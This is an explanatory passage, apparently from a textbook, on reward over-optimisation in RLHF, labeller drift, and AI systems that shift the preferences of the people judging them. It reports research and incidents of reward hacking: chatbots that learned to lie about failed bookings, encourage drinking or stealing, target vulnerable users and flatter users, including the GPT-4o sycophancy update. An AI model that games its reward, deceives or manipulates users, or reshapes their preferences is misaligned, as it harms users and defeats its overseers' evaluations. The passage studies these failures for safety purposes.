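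Evidence from image generation is more favourable to comparisons. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) used the same scoring model to compare rewarding images by their raw scores with rewarding them by their win rates within a group. With raw scores, the images drifted towards a dark style, and win rates greatly reduced the drift. In a test on five scenarios, *ReinDriveGen* (2026) found that a pairwise reward produced more realistic vehicles in driving videos than separate scores did. The paper's explanation is that separate scoring turns negligible differences into misleading updates. That can't fully explain the *Pref-GRPO* result, because a win rate also counts a lead of 0.001 as a full win. A likelier explanation is that win rates limit how much an image can gain from an extreme score, though they don't help when the scorer ranks the wrong image first.

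DPO policies decline in a similar way, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates of DPO and related methods, as judged by GPT-4. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic curve.

### Deciding when to stop

Stopping at the first sign of a flaw in the judge would waste useful training, because a flawed judge can still improve a policy for a while. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed this on mathematics problems whose correct answers they used only for evaluation. The policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started at slightly below 67 per cent accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a weaker judge raised this to 72.6 per cent, after which accuracy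 fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3 per cent.

A developer without an answer key could not have located that peak, so Kenton and colleagues tried to make the exact stopping point less important. They also trained the policy to criticise its own solutions, and showed the criticism to the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level for much longer. They had to limit the criticism's length, because in early runs the critic won almost every time by writing more.

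**An independent judge.** A developer can have a second judge, not used in training, grade the same responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a weaker judge and graded it every 20 steps with a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's climbed to 72 per cent. Constant harshness in the stronger judge would not produce this pattern, but errors that change with the policy could.

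Randomly leaving out 30 to 50 per cent of the grading criteria at each step reduced the decline. On science questions, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was up to 57.4 per cent with this change, compared with 50.4 per cent without it. The training reward rose by less than two points, so it would not have revealed this improvement.

Several judges can all make the same mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires three models from different companies to agree, which guards against the quirks of any one model. But the panel uses the same criteria as the training judge, so it can't detect a flaw in them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in commercial use, trains on separate scores and evaluates with both a scoring model and a pairwise one. Both models start from Llama 3.1 70B and learn from the same preference data,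 so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

Where correct answers exist, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses them, rather than another judge, to measure how often the judge accepts wrong responses. Neither the policy nor the judge sees the correct answers. If a policy is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 30 per cent of its wrong responses, 18 per cent of all responses are wrong but rewarded. This check can't be used for poems or advice, where over-optimisation is hardest to see.

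Developers can collect new human comparisons between the current policy's responses and those of a fixed earlier model. This tests the responses the policy now produces, but small changes are difficult to detect. With 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a fall from 56 to 53 per cent could easily be chance. A sample of that size would also contain few examples of a rare but serious failure. People can be fooled too, and Kenton and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong.

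Length and style controls adjust the score or the evaluation so that long or heavily formatted responses gain no advantage, but they remove only the shortcuts the developer has thought of. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Arena-Hard's style correction also failed to expose the manipulative policy trained with a pairwise judge, and that policy scored 86.2 per cent on difficult prompts.

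**A KL budget.** Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it ended training earlier on the same curve without raising the curve. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The right budget also depends on the method, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained reward models on about 1,000 comparisons. The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests a budget of roughly log 1,000, or 6.9, for that many comparisons, but the severe decline came only at a KL divergence of about 200. Some of that divergence probably came from changes that had no effect on the reward. Even a budget of 6.9, however, would let the chatbot in the earlier example cite an invented study in every response.

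Developers can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues predict that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. For the curve in the table, four rounds would add about 2.05 at a KL divergence of 55, raising the gain from 1.48 to 3.53. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round starts from the previous round's final policy.

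Wolf and colleagues tested refitting the reward model over four rounds, using small models and a gold model in place of human labellers. Refitting raised the gold score and brought it closer to the learned score, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Some over-optimisation remained, and refitting can't correct a mistake that all the labellers make.

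Restarting each round from the original reference policy was the most reliable approach, contrary to the assumption behind the prediction. Policies that continued from the previous round had often lost much of their variety, and badly over-optimised ones did not recover even with a better reward model. A developer who notices the decline late should therefore return to an earlier checkpoint before training again.

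## Handling preferences that change over time or because of the policy

The Bellman equation needs a reward function that stays the same throughout training, and a frozen reward model meets that condition. But the preferences it learned from can change, as when a labeller's standards drift during a session or a user's tastes change over months. The policy doesn't cause these changes, but they make the score less accurate. A chatbot can also change the tastes of the users who judge it, and so raise its own reward.

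### Drift within a session

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine experienced developers graded a language model's outputs to build automatic checks. Several changed their criteria while grading. Two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most entries were proper nouns. One developer gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

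The paper calls this criteria drift and doubts that more time would end it, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such people change their standards or only react to the particular outputs in front of them. Either way, the labels depend partly on which responses the labeller saw. Written criteria don't prevent this, since participants in *iRULER* (2026) found flaws in their own criteria once they applied them to real writing.

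Attention can drift as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which each person labelled 200 images in sequence. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this person because of the drift, so the case doesn't show how common such drift is.

Suppose a labeller picks the better response 90 per cent of the time for 120 pairs, then guesses on the remaining 80. Across all 200 pairs, the better response wins 74 per cent of the time, and the fitted gap in scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The better response still ranks higher, but if the medical questions always come last, their gaps shrink more than the others. Putting the pairs in random order spreads the guesses evenly across topics.

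Side-by-side comparisons hold up well if the labeller merely becomes stricter, but not if the labeller starts to care more about brevity halfway through.

Developers can detect drift in labellers' judgements by secretly repeating items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device they found annoying. Of 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave 61 the same label as before and the other gave 67 the same label. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days, with no trend within either batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Averaging over more labellers helps less if they all tire in the same way, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that such distortions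 may persist in the trained model.

### Changing tastes and new labels

The standard response to changing preferences is to collect new labels. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer the longer of two answers in January and 40 per cent do in July. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of labels from both months, 55 per cent of the labels favour the longer answer, so the model still favours length. A thousand new comparisons would easily reveal the change, and the developer could retrain on those alone. This works well when preferences change slowly and for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. It does little about drift within a session, because preferences will drift in the new sessions too.

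New labels also can't show whether the new taste should replace the old one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her latest label clearly favors fast food, but she gave the earlier instruction to overrule requests like this one.

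### People who are still learning what they like

People sometimes seem to change their tastes when they are only discovering them. A viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers may have liked thrillers best all along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what a machine can infer by watching someone like this, whose true reward function is fixed but who doesn't yet know the best choice.

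The answer depends on how the person learns. If the viewer is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks towards zero, a machine that always recommends their previous choice does almost as well as they do. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the reward function. If the viewer settles on watching only thrillers, their choices don't show whether they find comedies almost as good or unbearable.

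The machine can learn more if the viewer keeps making mistakes of a known kind. A Boltzmann learner chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's estimated reward), and its estimates approach the true rewards. If β is 1 and the viewer settles into choosing thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 and documentaries 10, then thrillers are worth log 2, or 0.69, more than comedies, and comedies are worth log 3, or 1.10, more than documentaries. The machine can use the frequencies from the whole history, because choices based on poor early estimates make up a shrinking share of it. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the machine can infer the size of the gaps only by assuming a pattern of mistakes.

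A person's preferences can even be easier to infer while they are still learning. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), a person presses one of two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again reveals that they like apples.

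When a machine infers a reward function from a beginner's behaviour, it has to account for the fact that the beginner is still learning. Giles and Chan simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. When the machine wrongly treated the learner's behaviour as stable, it assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. Accounting for learning but getting its details wrong did much less harm. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording their answers.

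In both papers, the machine only observes. A recommender that also chooses what the viewer sees could keep them from ever discovering that they like documentaries.

### A reward function that the policy can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover a system that affects the person judging it. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has states s and actions a, as usual, and also a set of cognitive states θ. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects their judgement, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the transition probabilities cover both kinds of state:

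T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The action can therefore change the reward function that applies at the next step.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original self. The original Bob gives 10 to each step of being left alone and −100 to each step of conspiracy theories, even steps when he would enjoy them. The changed Bob gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to conspiracy theories. These are the totals over two steps if Bob starts as his original self.

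| Policy | Original preferences | Changed preferences | Preferences at each step | Preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob alone twice | 20 | −200 | 20 | 20 |
| Show conspiracy theories twice | −200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Evaluating either policy by Bob's original preferences gives the opposite result to evaluating it by his changed ones. Judging each step by Bob's preferences at that step favours leaving him alone, but only because the episode is short. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when a change in preferences is permanent, this objective always leads the system to cause it if the system looks far enough ahead and the average reward would be higher after the change.

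The editor who wanted consistent spelling got a workable reward once the state recorded the previous spelling. A developer could similarly add θ to the state, and the Bellman equation would hold again. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories turns their model into an ordinary Markov decision process, provided the state records the history. Standard reinforcement learning therefore still applies when preferences change, but the developer has to choose the rule. Simply adding θ to the state amounts to judging each step by the preferences held at that step, and this rule leads the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

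### Whose verdict to maximise

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table covers the four main objectives and extends Bob's case to three steps.

| Preferences that count | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The system leaves him alone | Ignores anything he later learns or comes to want |
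| Current, at each step | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | He becomes a conspiracy theorist | Ignores any objection he had beforehand |
| All that he could come to have | The system leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Scoring a system by Bob's initial preferences isn't always safe, even though changing him can't change how it is scored. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will win him back if he loses interest. New labels don't help, because Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. Initial preferences can also favour changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry, which he then hates.

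Under the unanimous rule, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. From the acceptable policies, the rule selects one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. The original Bob prefers being left alone to everything else, so he vetoes every alternative. The rule could also block a tutor or a therapist, who has to change people to be useful, because a single unreasonable future self can veto the change.

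A better formula may not exist. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers, in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but is glad of it once she is energised. Many people would follow Bob's original preferences but Diana's changed ones, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

Changing the numbers wouldn't resolve the conflict. If the original Bob thinks becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, he could give it −1,000, or whatever it takes to outweigh his later self's preferences, but the changed Bob could then raise his own numbers too. This is again the problem of comparing utilities between people, except that here the people are two versions of Bob, who can't both be present to negotiate.

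Changing how far ahead the system plans gives only partial control. Converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead does not convert him. Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but reduces trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead avoids it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

These are toy examples built to make objectives fail, so they don't show how often objectives would fail in real systems. Standard RLHF also limits the danger, because a policy can't change a frozen reward model's scores by changing people's preferences. The risk is greater when a developer keeps training on feedback from the people the model talks to. Even within one response, the model can flatter or mislead the person about to judge it, which is why Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to maximising final preferences.

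### Training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, and had other language models play the users. The simulated users asked for support with personal problems, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and opinions on politics. In each round, they rated the latest model's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained on both.

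Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to go on drinking or stealing, and told others that a failed booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could pick them out by an arbitrary cue such as a favourite colour. When users' vulnerability was not clear from the opening messages, the chatbot had to find out during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

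The remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety data made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. After another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity mostly missed the change, and showed no difference from the original model when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

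Most of this is over-optimisation against a flawed judge and doesn't change anyone's preferences, which is why Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming". A user who can't see that a booking failed, for example, has the same preferences as before. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot persuaded hesitant users to try something harmful, and they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But the researchers wrote that enjoyment into the simulation and accept that it is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot will learn to get reward this way if it can, but not how many real people would respond as the simulated users did.

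It also shows a limit of collecting new labels, because the behaviour grew more extreme during training even though every round used fresh feedback on the latest model. Paid annotators are somewhat safer judges than users because the model usually has no information about them, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback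 can favour agreeable answers.

Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial measured approval partly through the same thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval. On 27 April the company changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

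This is the company's early assessment. The company reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed. The account also contains no evidence that ChatGPT changed what people like, and users who already enjoyed flattery would have given the same ratings.

OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if users tire of flattery, as they tire of clickbait. But if a chatbot gradually made people fonder of flattery, their long-term satisfaction would rise too, and the new measure would reward the chatbot for changing their preferences.
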